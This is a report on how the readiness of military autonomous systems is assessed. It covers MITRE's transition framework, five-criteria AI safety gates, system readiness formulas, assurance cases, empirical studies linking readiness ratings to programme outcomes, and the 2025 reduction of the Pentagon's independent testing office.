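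### The Transition Maturity Framework

A drone that works well and suits its crew can still never reach the fleet, because nobody has budgeted for it or a factory can't make enough. MITRE's *An Actionable Framework for Transitioning Technology to the Warfighter* (2026) therefore adds four ratings to the technology level. Manufacturing readiness covers whether industry can produce the system at the right price and rate. Transition confidence covers a programme office's commitment, and requirements readiness covers whether the system meets an approved, funded need. Warfighter readiness covers whether troops are willing and able to adopt it.

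Most of the evidence isn't test data. For example, a signed agreement and committed money support transition level 8, while limited trials with troops help support warfighter level 7. MITRE advises teams to find the lowest rating, identify who can raise it, and collect the evidence that person needs for the next decision. If the drone scored 7 for technology but 3 for warfighter readiness, the next step would be training and exercises with sailors, and further work on the sonar could wait.

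The Pentagon's Operational Energy-Innovation Directorate funded the framework and built it into how it selects and manages projects in fiscal year 2025. Its director praises the results, but a sponsor's praise is weak evidence that projects now succeed more often. The framework also depends on Pentagon paperwork that can change quickly. MITRE's 2025 edition tied several requirements levels to a process the Pentagon has since replaced, so the 2026 edition defines them differently.

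The framework does little to address the objections that concern autonomy. Its technology scale is the standard one, and its other four scales don't measure how the machine behaves. MITRE plans to add a software scale.

### Five gates for military AI

Browne, a US Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, go further towards judging the AI itself. They would keep staged levels but require a system to meet a minimum standard on five criteria.

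| Criterion | What evaluators would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Whether the system ever breaks its orders or legal limits when experts try to provoke it | How much alignment is enough is partly a value judgement |
| Justified confidence | Error rates in many conditions, under attack and with users | It may take thousands of simulated missions |
| Governance | Who monitors the system, records its versions and can switch it off | Officials may just tick boxes |
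| Data readiness | Whether training and test data cover the mission | Combat data are scarce, and simulated data may mislead |
| Human readiness | Whether users have procedures and have used the system correctly in exercises | Much of this must wait until the system is nearly finished |

A strong result on one criterion can't make up for failure on another. For example, an aircraft's recognition software might score well on summer images, but evaluators would mark down its data readiness for winter until developers collected images of snow. In an emergency, commanders could still field a system with a shortfall, but they would know what the shortfall was.

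Browne and Bailey want an independent team to make these judgements, and they argue that existing simulators, test data and training exercises make their framework practical now. But they don't set the minimum standards. They say a 5% error rate may or may not be tolerable, depending on whether the system controls a weapon or only offers advice. That is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decision to each programme. The criteria also overlap, since performance with users counts towards both confidence and human readiness.

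Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024) applied an earlier version of the framework to hypothetical systems in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*. The systems often fell short despite high technology readiness levels. According to Vasquez and colleagues, a system at technology readiness level 9 could score as low as 1. The framework is therefore stricter than the nine-level scale, but showing that it is also more accurate would require applying it to real systems and checking whether those with low scores later had more problems.

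Vasquez and colleagues have tried to automate part of the assessment with RAIL, a program in which several language models each examine one aspect of a written description, such as data quality or whether the data can legally be used. A known weakness caps the overall level, and a final model may lower the result but never raise it above the cap. In tests on graduate theses, RAIL avoided the inflated ratings that a single model tended to give. An earlier chatbot by other researchers gave the same level as experts for four of eight real prototypes and came within one level for another three.

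Such tools might help an office sort through hundreds of proposals, but RAIL is unsuitable for judging a contractor's claims because it lowers a rating only if the description gives explicit evidence of a weakness, and treats omissions as neutral. A company could therefore protect its rating by not mentioning that its drone has not searched mud.

### Combining technology and integration levels

Engineers at Stevens Institute of Technology proposed a system readiness level in the 2000s to account for the connections between a system's parts. It uses a second scale, the integration readiness levels, which run from 1, when engineers have identified a connection between two technologies, to 9, when the connection has worked in real missions. Reviewers therefore need test data on each connection as well as each technology.

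The formula first divides every level by 9, to give numbers between 0 and 1. If *t*ⱼ is the resulting technology score for component *j*, and *c*ᵢⱼ is the integration score for the connection between components *i* and *j*, then the readiness of component *i* within the system is

*s*ᵢ = (*c*ᵢ₁*t*₁ + *c*ᵢ₂*t*₂ + … + *c*ᵢₙ*t*ₙ) / *m*ᵢ

where *m*ᵢ is the number of components it connects to, counting itself. A component's connection to itself scores 1, and a missing connection scores 0. The system's score is the average of all the *s*ᵢ.

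Suppose the drone consists only of its sonar, at technology level 7, and its recognition software, at level 5. The connection between them is at integration level 4. Dividing each level by 9 gives scores of 0.778, 0.556 and 0.444.

Sonar: (1 × 0.778 + 0.444 × 0.556) / 2 = 0.512

Software: (0.444 × 0.778 + 1 × 0.556) / 2 = 0.451

System: (0.512 + 0.451) / 2 = 0.48

The objection is the one that applies to averaging the drone's three ratings: the levels are ranks, and this arithmetic treats them as quantities.

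Renumbering the levels can change which of two designs looks more mature. Suppose design A has a sonar at level 9 and software at level 4, while design B has both at level 6, with equally good connections. With two components, the formula depends on the sum of the technology levels, so A leads by 13 to 12. If most of the development work lies between levels 4 and 6, someone might renumber levels 4, 6 and 9 as 2, 6 and 9 to reflect this. The order is the same, but B now leads by 12 to 11. The official descriptions give no reason to prefer either set of numbers.

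Like an average, the score can hide a weak component. A drone with a sonar at level 9 and software at level 3 would also score 0.48.

The formula's defenders could use it only to follow one programme over time. Even then, a rise from 0.48 to 0.52 might come from improving either the connection or the already mature sonar by one level. The table of ratings that goes into the formula is probably the most useful part of the exercise, because engineers have to examine every connection to fill it in.

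Taking the lowest rating, as Lavin and colleagues do, avoids the multiplication. The drone's lowest rating is the 4 for the connection between the sonar and the software, so engineers would work on that connection next. This method still assumes that a 4 for integration is comparable to a 4 for technology. MITRE lists both the integration and system scales as optional additions to its framework. To validate the combined score, researchers would have to compare the scores of many programmes with their later faults, delays and costs.

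### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or fit for a stated purpose. Unlike a grade, it includes the reasoning behind the judgment. Engineers begin with a main claim, break it down until each part is specific enough to test, and explain why the evidence supports each part. They also record "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and try to answer them. The Department of Defense recommends starting the case during development, so that engineers can still change the design and tests to address gaps in the argument.

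The main claim about the drone might be that it recognises at least 90% of the mines on sand or firm mud, at depths of 10 to 50 metres, in currents of up to one knot. The table shows part of the case.

| Supporting claim | Evidence so far | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The sonar produces clear images in these conditions | Sea trials of the prototype | A crosscurrent may smear the images |
| The software recognises mines on sand | Sea trials with dummy mines | It may be detecting drag marks beside them |
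| The software recognises mines on mud | Stored images | Real mud may look different |
| The version in service behaves like the tested one | Both versions ran on the same stored images | Small differences may change the drone's route |

The engineers could answer the second defeater by having divers place some dummy mines without dragging them. Answering the third requires sea trials, so they should either run them or limit the main claim to sand. Rating the software at level 5 reflects the same weakness, but the table also shows which trial would remove it.

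Assurance cases can use almost any evidence, including simulations, mathematical proofs and design documents, so they are useful for claims about very rare failures, which trials alone can't support. For machine learning, the Department of Defense refers to a process called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). NASA's Ames Research Center has developed software for recording and managing the arguments in assurance cases.

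The department warns that cases for complex systems take a lot of time and become difficult to manage. It is also hard to calculate how much confidence the whole argument deserves. If reviewers are 90% confident in each of the drone's four supporting claims, and their doubts are independent, they should be about 66% confident that all four are true (0.9⁴). But the doubts may overlap, since an unusual current could spoil both the images and the recognition. Depending on the overlap, the figure could be between 60% and 90%, and it would still be based on four human judgements.

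The department expects assurance cases to reveal problems earlier and improve communication, but it offers no measurements of either effect. The quality of an assurance case depends on the people who write and check it. A contractor selling a drone has little reason to look hard for defeaters, so an independent team should also look for them.

### The case for one common scale

According to GAO's *Appendix VIII*, experts agree that technology readiness levels are the most common measure for communicating how ready a technology is. The scale is useful because a sonar engineer and a budget official can both understand roughly what a 6 means, and an official comparing 40 technologies doesn't have time to read 40 assurance cases. US law on Milestone B also uses wording from the scale.

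Every new scale loses some of the benefit of a common one. Vasquez and colleagues match level 4 of the machine learning scale with level 5 of the standard scale, so two teams could report different numbers for the same work. The trust, human and warfighter scales overlap in how they cover users, so a programme that adopted all of them would need several similar reviews of the same sailors. However, the standard scale is less uniform than it looks, since Bakke and Haskins found that definitions vary across the literature.

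None of the alternatives has enough evidence behind it to justify replacing the standard scale. It seems best to keep the scale for a first comparison, add the human level, and attach the few facts that a single number leaves out. Full assurance cases would be reserved for systems that could kill someone or lose a ship. For the drone's software, the entry might read: "Version 12. Level 6 on sand, where it recognised 66 of 70 mines over seven sorties. Level 5 on mud, from stored images only. Human level 4, with no trials by ordinary sailors."

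## What programme records show about readiness ratings and test results

A readiness assessment takes experts' time and test money, so officials should want to know whether its ratings predict how programmes turn out. If they do, programmes that begin with mature technology should be more likely to finish on schedule, stay within budget or produce a machine that works for its users. Most of the research covers schedules and costs, although users probably care more about whether the machine works, for example whether a mine-search drone finds mines.

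Weapon programmes rarely publish their technology readiness levels, so researchers have to ask programme managers, rely on auditors' annual reviews or estimate the levels from other records.

### GAO's 23 technologies

The Pentagon adopted readiness levels after GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), a study of 23 technologies. Nineteen came from five weapon programmes and four from the car maker Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. Auditors asked each technology's managers what level it had reached when it entered a product's design, and the answers ranged from 2 to 9. The auditors then compared the levels with what happened to four of the products.

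| Product | Levels at launch | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

The pattern is striking, but it comes from only four products, and GAO reprinted the same four rows in its 2020 guide without adding newer programmes. The table covers 13 technologies, but the five in the Comanche share a single cost overrun, so they are not five independent cases. If maturity made no difference, the two products that overran would still be the two with the least mature technologies one time in six.

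Those two products are also both weapons, while the other two are a commercial satellite and a Jaguar car. A combat helicopter can run late for reasons that don't apply to a car. The auditors acknowledged that the army had changed the Comanche's scope, funding and pace, and that immature technology was only one cause of its problems.

GAO's choice of cases makes the contrast sharper than it would be in a random sample. It picked companies with a reputation for developing products quickly, and weapon programmes, some of which had known problems. The managers also rated their technologies afterwards, knowing how each programme was going. Someone running a late programme might remember the technology as less mature than it had seemed at the time.

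Another difficulty is that some of the difference in the table comes from when each schedule officially began. Ford had worked on voice-activated controls for more than ten years before it included them in the Jaguar's development in 1995. Hughes put off its satellite for more than ten years while its solar cells matured. None of that time counts as delay, because both companies started the official schedule after the research was done. A weapon programme that starts at level 3 does the same research after its official schedule has begun.

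It can still be wise to wait for a technology to mature, because a laboratory expects some tests to fail, whereas a failed test in a weapon programme can hold up a large team. Ford's product managers could also reject a technology, as they did with a night-vision system at readiness level 8 because it cost too much. But the table can't show that troops would get a weapon any sooner if its programme waited.

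The study's individual histories are more persuasive than its table. One describes a periscope that uses cameras and cables instead of a long tube running down through the submarine. Developers tested it on land in 1991, which GAO equates with level 5. The navy then tried it at sea on the USS *Memphis* in 1992 and 1993, which programme officials considered equivalent to level 9. The navy did not require it for the new Virginia class submarine until 1995. The submarine's whole layout depended on the periscope, and the earlier tests would have revealed a failure before the navy committed to that design.

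Starting with mature technologies didn't guarantee a good result, though. GAO also praised the Marine Corps' new amphibious assault vehicle programme, which had let its key technologies mature first and was within 15% of its cost and schedule estimates in 1999. The Pentagon cancelled the vehicle in 2011, after years of rising costs and poor reliability. The Comanche programme started with immature technologies. GAO later thought it promising because most of its critical technologies had finally matured, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal, but by then the expected wait for a first capability had grown from nine years to 21. The army cancelled it in 2004.

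### Delays in spacecraft programmes

*Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) uses a larger sample, comparing the starting readiness levels of 28 NASA programmes with how late they finished. It measures delay as a share of the original schedule estimate, so a project planned for four years that took six had slipped by 50%.

| Level at start | Average slip | Slip predicted by the fitted curve |
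|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% |

The curve they fitted is

slip = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × level)

so each extra level cuts the expected slip by about 43%. According to the researchers, the curve accounts for 94% of the variation, but this is the variation among the five averages in the table. Individual programmes differed far more. At every level, including 4, at least one programme finished almost exactly on time. At the other extreme, a second curve fitted to the worst programme at each level implies a slip of roughly 220% at level 4, which means taking more than three times as long as planned. A manager who knew only that a spacecraft was at level 4 would have good reason to worry but couldn't give a useful delivery date.

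The researchers gave each spacecraft a single level by averaging the levels of its components, weighted by cost, and rounding down. Suppose the mine-search drone's sonar (level 7) accounts for half its cost, its navigation (level 6) for a fifth and its recognition software (level 5) for the rest. The weighted average is 6.2, so the drone is rated 6, even though the software, the part most likely to delay it, is only at level 5.

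The slip also depends on the first estimate. A cautious manager who allows two extra years for trouble may show no slip, even if the work takes just as long. Dubos and colleagues suspected that this explained the punctual programmes at levels 4 and 5, but they had no data on schedule margins. Their results probably show that people underestimate how long immature technology will take. They suggest that officials see the chance of various delays, instead of a single date, and allow more time when the level is low.

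*Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (Conrow, 2011) re-examined several earlier assertions about schedule risk and how to model it. Conrow later worked on a similar question for weapons.

### Disagreement about cost

Studies of American military projects mostly find less delay where technology is more mature, but their findings on cost conflict. *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters* (Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, 2012) presented an early analysis of weapon programmes, including the Global Hawk, Gray Eagle and Reaper uncrewed aircraft. The finished article was *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015). *Effectiveness of Competitive Prototyping and Preliminary Design Review Prior to Milestone B* (Fast, 2014) used the cost and schedule reports that major programmes send to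 Congress. *Exploring Performance in Science and Technology Programs* (Ritschel, Drylie and colleagues, 2021) looked at much smaller research projects.

| Study | Sample | Delay when technology was more mature | Cost when technology was more mature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues (2012) | 32 weapon programmes | Less | Less growth |
| Katz and colleagues (2015) | Weapon programmes in full development | Less | No clear difference |
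| Fast | 89 major programmes | No clear difference | Estimates fell more often |
| Ritschel and colleagues | 43 Air Force laboratory projects | Less | More growth |

Part of the explanation is that GAO and the Pentagon define "mature" differently. GAO wants every critical technology at level 7 when full development starts, whereas the Pentagon asks for level 6. Ritschel and colleagues summarise the 2015 article as finding that programmes that reached level 7 were less likely to fall behind schedule. In the dissertation on the same subject, Katz found no evidence that meeting the Pentagon's standard made a difference to cost or schedule. Level 6 may be too low to matter, or most programmes may reach it on paper, leaving too few others for comparison.

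The Katz results changed between 2012 and 2015, which shows how much they depend on the sample and the method. The early analysis started with 128 entries in GAO's reports and dropped ships and any programme with too little data. From the remaining 54, the researchers picked 32 at random, with equal numbers from the army, navy, air force and joint programmes. Seventeen of the 32 were still in progress. The fitted curves matched the data almost perfectly for both cost and delay, but the researchers had first grouped the programmes by maturity, which hides most of the scatter. They planned to add programmes and try other statistical methods. The link with cost does not appear in the published article.

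Katz and colleagues did find that programmes with more mature designs, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, had less cost growth and less delay. This may help to explain why Fast found that estimated cost per unit had fallen more often in a group of 33 programmes than in the other 56 that reported to Congress for 2011. GAO had identified the 33 as having both reached level 6 with prototypes and held an early design review before Milestone B. The reviews might explain the difference as much as the technology does, and Fast's method can't separate the two.

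His comparison group was also a mixture, since some of the 56 might have done the same things without GAO recording it. The costs were estimates that could still change. He counted a schedule as broken only if it had slipped by at least six months, so a programme five months late counted the same as one on time.

Mature projects had more cost growth, but in a laboratory, spending more than the original contract may be a sign of success. An Air Force laboratory tends to put more money into research that is going well, and moving to a demonstration brings new problems to pay for. The finding is therefore probably not an argument against maturity.

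This result may also be due to chance. Ritschel and colleagues began with 165 projects but could use only 43, of which five were at levels 6 or 7. They ran 77 comparisons between levels and outcomes. Twelve looked significant at first, but seven of those failed a check for small samples. That left five, and chance alone would be expected to produce about four significant results in 77 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers warn that some of the links they found may be spurious.

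### Ratings compared with operational test findings

Readiness levels could help predict whether a weapon will pass its operational test even if they are a poor guide to cost, but hardly anyone has checked. *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution* (Kamp and Malalla, 2019) came closest by combining GAO's judgements of technology maturity with problems that the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported in the same year. Kamp and Malalla collected 151 yearly observations of 48 major programmes from reports published between 2007 and 2017. For each observation, they noted whether testers had reported any of 11 kinds of problem, such as poor reliability, faulty software or parts that didn't work together.

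They then estimated how each kind of problem related to GAO's judgement, holding other factors constant. As one would expect, programmes with integration problems were less likely to have their technology rated mature. If a programme without such problems had a 50% chance of being rated mature, an otherwise similar programme with them would have about a 23% chance.

Software problems showed the opposite pattern. If the same programme had them, its chance of being rated mature would rise from 50% to about 93%. Kamp and Malalla point out that testers tend to find software faults late, when the rest of the system has usually matured. By the time of an operational test, a favourable maturity rating therefore gives buyers of autonomous systems little reassurance that the software works.

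The researchers had to estimate readiness levels on the nine-point scale themselves, mostly from the tests and reviews each programme had completed. For example, they counted any programme that had passed Milestone C as level 8. The level therefore partly measures how far a programme had got through the acquisition process, and a weapon that entered production with serious faults would still receive an 8. The researchers found that programmes with lower levels had longer delays, but a programme that is running late also reaches its tests later, so delays could lower the estimated level as well as result from low readiness.

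The data leave out cancelled programmes, which removes some of the worst failures. Requiring a report from both offices in the same year also excluded about 90% of major programmes in any given year. The 151 observations provide less evidence than 151 separate cases would, because programmes such as the F-35 fighter appear many times. Kamp and Malalla tested their model on 14 observations they had set aside, and it predicted GAO's judgement correctly for 11 of them. Always guessing "mature" would have been right a little over half the time, so the model has some predictive power, though 14 observations is a small test.

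They also cite a 2014 study by Bailey and colleagues, who found that the engineering work underlying a readiness assessment predicted a programme's quality and performance, while the assessment itself did not. This seems plausible. If a trial shows that the drone's software misses mines on mud, engineers can fix it. When reviewers then move the software from level 5 to level 6, they are only recording the improvement.

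The evidence on building prototypes, which levels 6 and 7 depend on, is also mixed. Fast describes a 1992 study of 287 programmes for the research organisation RAND, which found no significant difference in outcomes between programmes with prototypes and those without. A later RAND review concluded that costs grew less when programmes used what they had learned from prototypes before committing to full development. The second finding is narrower, and it makes sense that prototypes help only when programmes act on the results.

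### How long each step takes

Managers can also use past ratings to plan. In ICEAA's *Journal of Cost Analysis and Parametrics* (2026), Kyle Coughlin describes a model that the Aerospace Corporation fitted to 10,490 completed technology projects in a public NASA database, by far the largest sample in this field. The model estimates the probability that a project will move from one readiness level to another in a given time. For example, a project has a 41% chance of going from level 2 to level 5 within two years, and a 90% chance within 8.5 years.

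The published parameters also imply a median time for each step.

| Step | Median time in days |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 125 |
| 2 to 3 | 234 |
| 3 to 4 | 151 |
| 4 to 5 | 210 |
| 5 to 6 | 258 |
| 6 to 7 | 144 |
| 7 to 8 | 343 |
| 8 to 9 | 71 |

The steps between levels are clearly uneven, which is another reason not to average levels as if they were equal units. The spread within each step is even more important. The median project takes 258 days to go from level 5 to level 6, but by the model's estimate, four in five projects would take between about 67 days and 2.7 years, and one in ten would take longer.

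When the developers tested the model on projects they had held back, the share that fell within its ranges was within about ten percentage points of what it should have been. This supports using the model for early-stage NASA research. Fewer than 1,000 projects involve levels 7 to 9, so the last few rows of the table are much less certain. The step from level 6 to 7, which is surprisingly quick in the table, may take longer for a navy that needs a new prototype and a season at sea. Autonomous systems are one of 17 categories in the database, which is weighted heavily towards propulsion, sensors, materials and life support.

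About 7.5% of the projects with a known ending were cancelled or finished at the level where they started, and the model lowers every probability to allow for this. It doesn't include any measure of how good the tests were. Research contracts often run for a fixed term, so some of these times probably reflect the length of the funding as much as the difficulty of the work. The model can help a manager judge whether a schedule is realistic, but it doesn't predict whether the resulting machine will work as intended.

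### Three cases closer to autonomy

Programmes seldom publish their readiness levels, so it is hard to find an uncrewed system whose rating can be compared with its test results. Three older American programmes at least show when a readiness level would have been a useful warning.

The Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition, one of the programmes in GAO's table, was a small gliding weapon designed to steer towards the sound of tanks and then home in on one with an infrared seeker, without human guidance. When full development began, its acoustic sensor was at level 2 and its other key technologies were at level 3, so nobody had yet shown the basic parts working together even in a laboratory. The technologies had bypassed the army's research organisations, and the programme manager had to accept them with little information about their condition. Risk assessments at the time often missed such dangers,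 which a readiness level would have made clear.

GAO blamed the technologies for much of the 88% cost growth. Its figures don't separate the sensors from the software that interpreted their data, so the case can't establish whether readiness ratings would have singled out the autonomy as the weak point. Every component was at level 2 or 3, so the ratings would have marked all of them as immature.

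The US Army wanted its Future Combat Systems programme to connect 14 weapon systems, including ground robots and small uncrewed aircraft, through one network. In March 2008, GAO found that 42 of the programme's 44 critical technologies were still immature. By then the army was halfway through the development schedule and had spent about $12 billion over five years. The Pentagon later cancelled the programme. Technical problems, cost, the army's buying strategy and weak oversight all contributed.

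Here the low ratings were an accurate warning, but the army had started full development anyway. A low rating can't stop a programme if officials are willing to proceed. The 44 separate ratings also couldn't show whether the network would connect 14 systems in battle, which was the design's main purpose.

By contrast, the Predator flew missions over Bosnia in 1995, years before the Pentagon adopted readiness levels, but DOT&E judged it neither operationally effective nor operationally suitable in its 2001 report on the aircraft's operational test. The Predator had trouble locating targets accurately, its communications were poor, and even fairly mild bad weather restricted it. Evaluators also found serious problems with reliability, maintenance and the design of the operators' controls. Pilots flew the aircraft by remote control, so its record is a comparison from the history of uncrewed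 aircraft, not a test of autonomy.

A review team could have justified a high rating for the same aircraft. It was a finished system that had already flown real missions, which is close to the official description of level 9. The rating would not have shown the problems with rain, radios or repairs, because the scale doesn't cover them.

Commanders kept using the Predator, and within weeks of the report it was flying armed over Afghanistan. They weren't necessarily wrong, because the evaluators had judged the aircraft against its written requirements, whereas a commander in Afghanistan's alternative was to have nothing that could watch a road all day.

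## Faster fielding and the dispute over independent testing

Supporters of faster buying, like the commanders who kept flying the Predator, don't want to wait for a favourable test report. They want troops to use an early version of a machine and help improve it. Since 2025, the Pentagon has moved a long way towards this approach and has also cut back the office that independently oversees operational testing.

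### The middle-tier route

The main route for fielding weapons quickly is the middle tier of acquisition, which Congress created for programmes that can finish within about five years. Under rapid prototyping, a service builds a prototype, demonstrates it in an operational environment and can leave it with troops afterwards. Under rapid fielding, a service buys a design that needs little further development and aims to start production within six months.

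On the traditional route, the main operational test comes before full-rate production and deployment. If the navy used rapid prototyping for its mine-search drone, it could give six prototypes to a detachment in the second year and keep them in use while engineers fixed the faults. It could then order 100 more based on the sailors' experience, and a full operational test might come after the order or not happen at all.

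A middle-tier programme skips Milestones A, B and C, so no official has to consider at Milestone B whether the technology has worked in a relevant environment. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is using this route more, and that some programmes entered it with immature technologies. Those programmes must fit research as well as engineering into their five years. GAO thinks requiring mature technologies would help the Pentagon deliver faster.

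The services' test agencies can still run operational trials of middle-tier programmes, and DOT&E can add such a programme to its oversight list. But the law doesn't name middle-tier programmes among those DOT&E must oversee, and GAO has asked Congress to consider whether it should. DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that the services could use the middle-tier route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO's summary doesn't report that any service has done so.

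### The case for speed

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay is itself harmful. In the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that adversaries together produce millions of drones a year, while the United States has been slow to field them in large numbers. A soldier who faces those drones now gains nothing from a better defence that arrives in 2030. On this view, a long test programme also leads to deaths, though these do not appear in test reports.

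Suppose the mine-search drone finds 70% of mines today and its engineers need three more years to reach the required 90%. In waters with 1,000 mines to find each year, the early version would find 2,100 over those three years. Without it, divers and crewed ships would have to find those mines.

Low prices strengthen the argument for faster fielding. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) promised every squad cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026 and gave more authority to training commands and operational units. If one of these drones crashes, the squad can launch another, so a fault that would ground a bomber for months may hardly matter. Troops can also try the drones in mud, rain and jamming that test planners did not anticipate, and report the results within days. Managers need freedom to change designs in response, and the Department of War's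 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* would let the executives in charge of each portfolio move money and adjust a system's features quickly.

Supporters also think outside oversight repeats what the services already do. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) reports that when the Pentagon cut DOT&E, it promised to remove redundancy and place "greater trust" in the services. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary who values DOT&E's work, partly agreed, telling the magazine that the office was burdensome, that its scope had grown and that scaling it back might make some sense.

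### The case for independent measurement

In the example above, the early drone also misses 900 mines. If the navy knows that the drone finds only 70%, it can search every area twice, which would raise the share to 91% if the two searches miss mines independently. If the navy believes the figure is 90%, it will search once and send ships through water where three mines in ten remain. Using the drone won't correct the mistake. Early use is a test only if someone records the results and can check them against the truth, and the navy doesn't know how many mines a real minefield contains.

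The same problem arises with expendable aerial drones. A squad that launches 30 and loses 20 may not know whether jamming, faulty software or poor handling brought them down. A unit would learn a great deal by logging every launch, but it probably won't keep a log under fire. A low price limits the financial loss when a system fails, but soldiers relying on a cheap counter-drone weapon may still die if it does.

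Critics also object to letting developers evaluate their own weapons. William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a programme's managers and builders may not give an honest account of whether they tested it properly. The services' test agencies are independent of the programme offices, but Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center points out in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that military testers still answer to their service. Service leaders have reasons to want a weapon fielded quickly. LaPlante doubted that the Air Force's test agency had enough influence to get a fault fixed.

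DOT&E can't legally shut down a programme when it finds problems, officials told CNN. It exerts influence mainly by approving test plans and writing reports that Congress and the press read. It can also make testing cheaper. Greg Zacharias, its former chief scientist, described helping the services choose a sample of flight tests they could afford. According to Responsible Statecraft, independent assessments have found that the office's testing work doesn't cause undue delay or expense. If that is right, cutting oversight will save less time than supporters of the cuts expect.

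### The May 2025 order

Hegseth signed the order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), on 27 May 2025. It limited DOT&E to its legally required functions, with 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. It also ended contractor support within a week, although the office could request contractors again after 60 days. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. That would be most of the office's budget, since Air & Space Forces Magazine found that the government had spent about $389 million on it so far that fiscal year.

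Published figures for the size of the cut differ because they count different things. GAO's audit of June 2026 counted 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut. Only 106 of these were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Press reports in 2025 gave a total staff of about 94, which is lower than GAO's count of civilians alone, perhaps because GAO included administrative staff and the press did not. The press figure of 46 after the cut consists of 30 civilians, 15 military staff and a senior executive, but the order appears to count that executive among the 30 civilians.

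Sources also give different figures for the oversight list. GAO's audit found a fall from 265 programmes to 173, figures that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross quoted in a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026)). DOT&E's published lists fell from 251 to 152, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025). GAO's totals may be higher because its audit covered classified programmes, which a public list might omit. Breaking Defense reported that the list stood at 173 before the order and that DOT&E then removed 90 programmes. It probably mistook the final figure for the starting one, since a fall from 265 to 173 is a cut of 92, close to the 90 it reported.

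| What the figure counts | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts (GAO) | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilians in post, if all 30 remaining posts are full | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Total staff (press) | about 94 | 46 | 51% |
| Programmes overseen (GAO) | 265 | 173 | 35% |
| Programmes on the published list | 251 | 152 | 39% |

The office lost staff faster than it lost programmes. By GAO's figures, it went from about two programmes for each authorised civilian post to nearly six. This ratio is only a rough guide to workload because it excludes military staff and contractors, and some programmes need far more attention than others.

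Some of the removals were harmless. Employees told GAO that some programmes had ended or merged, and that the office had decided others no longer needed oversight. In the most disputed removal, DOT&E gave up operational oversight of the Army's new XM7 rifle but kept live-fire oversight, although the Army was already issuing limited numbers under rapid-fielding authority. Live-fire tests can't show how soldiers cope with a heavier weapon on a long patrol, or how its parts wear in dust and cold. The Army's own testers still examine those questions, but DOT&E no longer checks their work.

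Oversight of the middle tier is even thinner. As of February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, about 14%, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). It had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand that work. Some of the other 95 or so efforts may be too small or simple to need DOT&E oversight. There is no published equivalent for the period before the cuts, so the 14% figure doesn't show how much of the gap they caused.

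### What the cuts have done so far

GAO found that when the office's support contract stopped, staff lost access for about two months to test data that the Institute for Defense Analyses managed. They also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know. Breaking Defense reports that electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise, which matters for drones because enemies often try to jam them.

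The more serious claim, that troops may receive weapons with undocumented faults, is a prediction by the same action officers. They know the work better than anyone outside the office, but they also have an interest in its future. GAO took the prediction seriously and concluded that effective oversight would be difficult if the staff shortages continued. There seems to be no public report so far of a weapon failing in troops' hands because of the reorganisation.

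That is weak reassurance after only 18 months, because major programmes are slow and most of the affected weapons probably haven't been fielded yet. A smaller office will also record fewer of the faults that exist.

Critics often cite the M16 rifle, which the Army sent to Vietnam despite known problems with jamming and ammunition. The case shows that soldiers can die when an armed service rushes a weapon into service without adequate testing. But it happened before Congress created DOT&E in 1983, so it can't show how many such failures the office has prevented.

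The benefits of the reorganisation are just as unproven. As of May 2026, the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts, according to the letter from Warren and Norcross. GAO's annual assessment found in July that the department was still struggling to deliver technology quickly and within budget. Congress has required the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, Responsible Statecraft reports.

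### Access to test reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. The office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which cites Bloomberg. Readers now need a military access card to open the reports, and getting one requires a background check.

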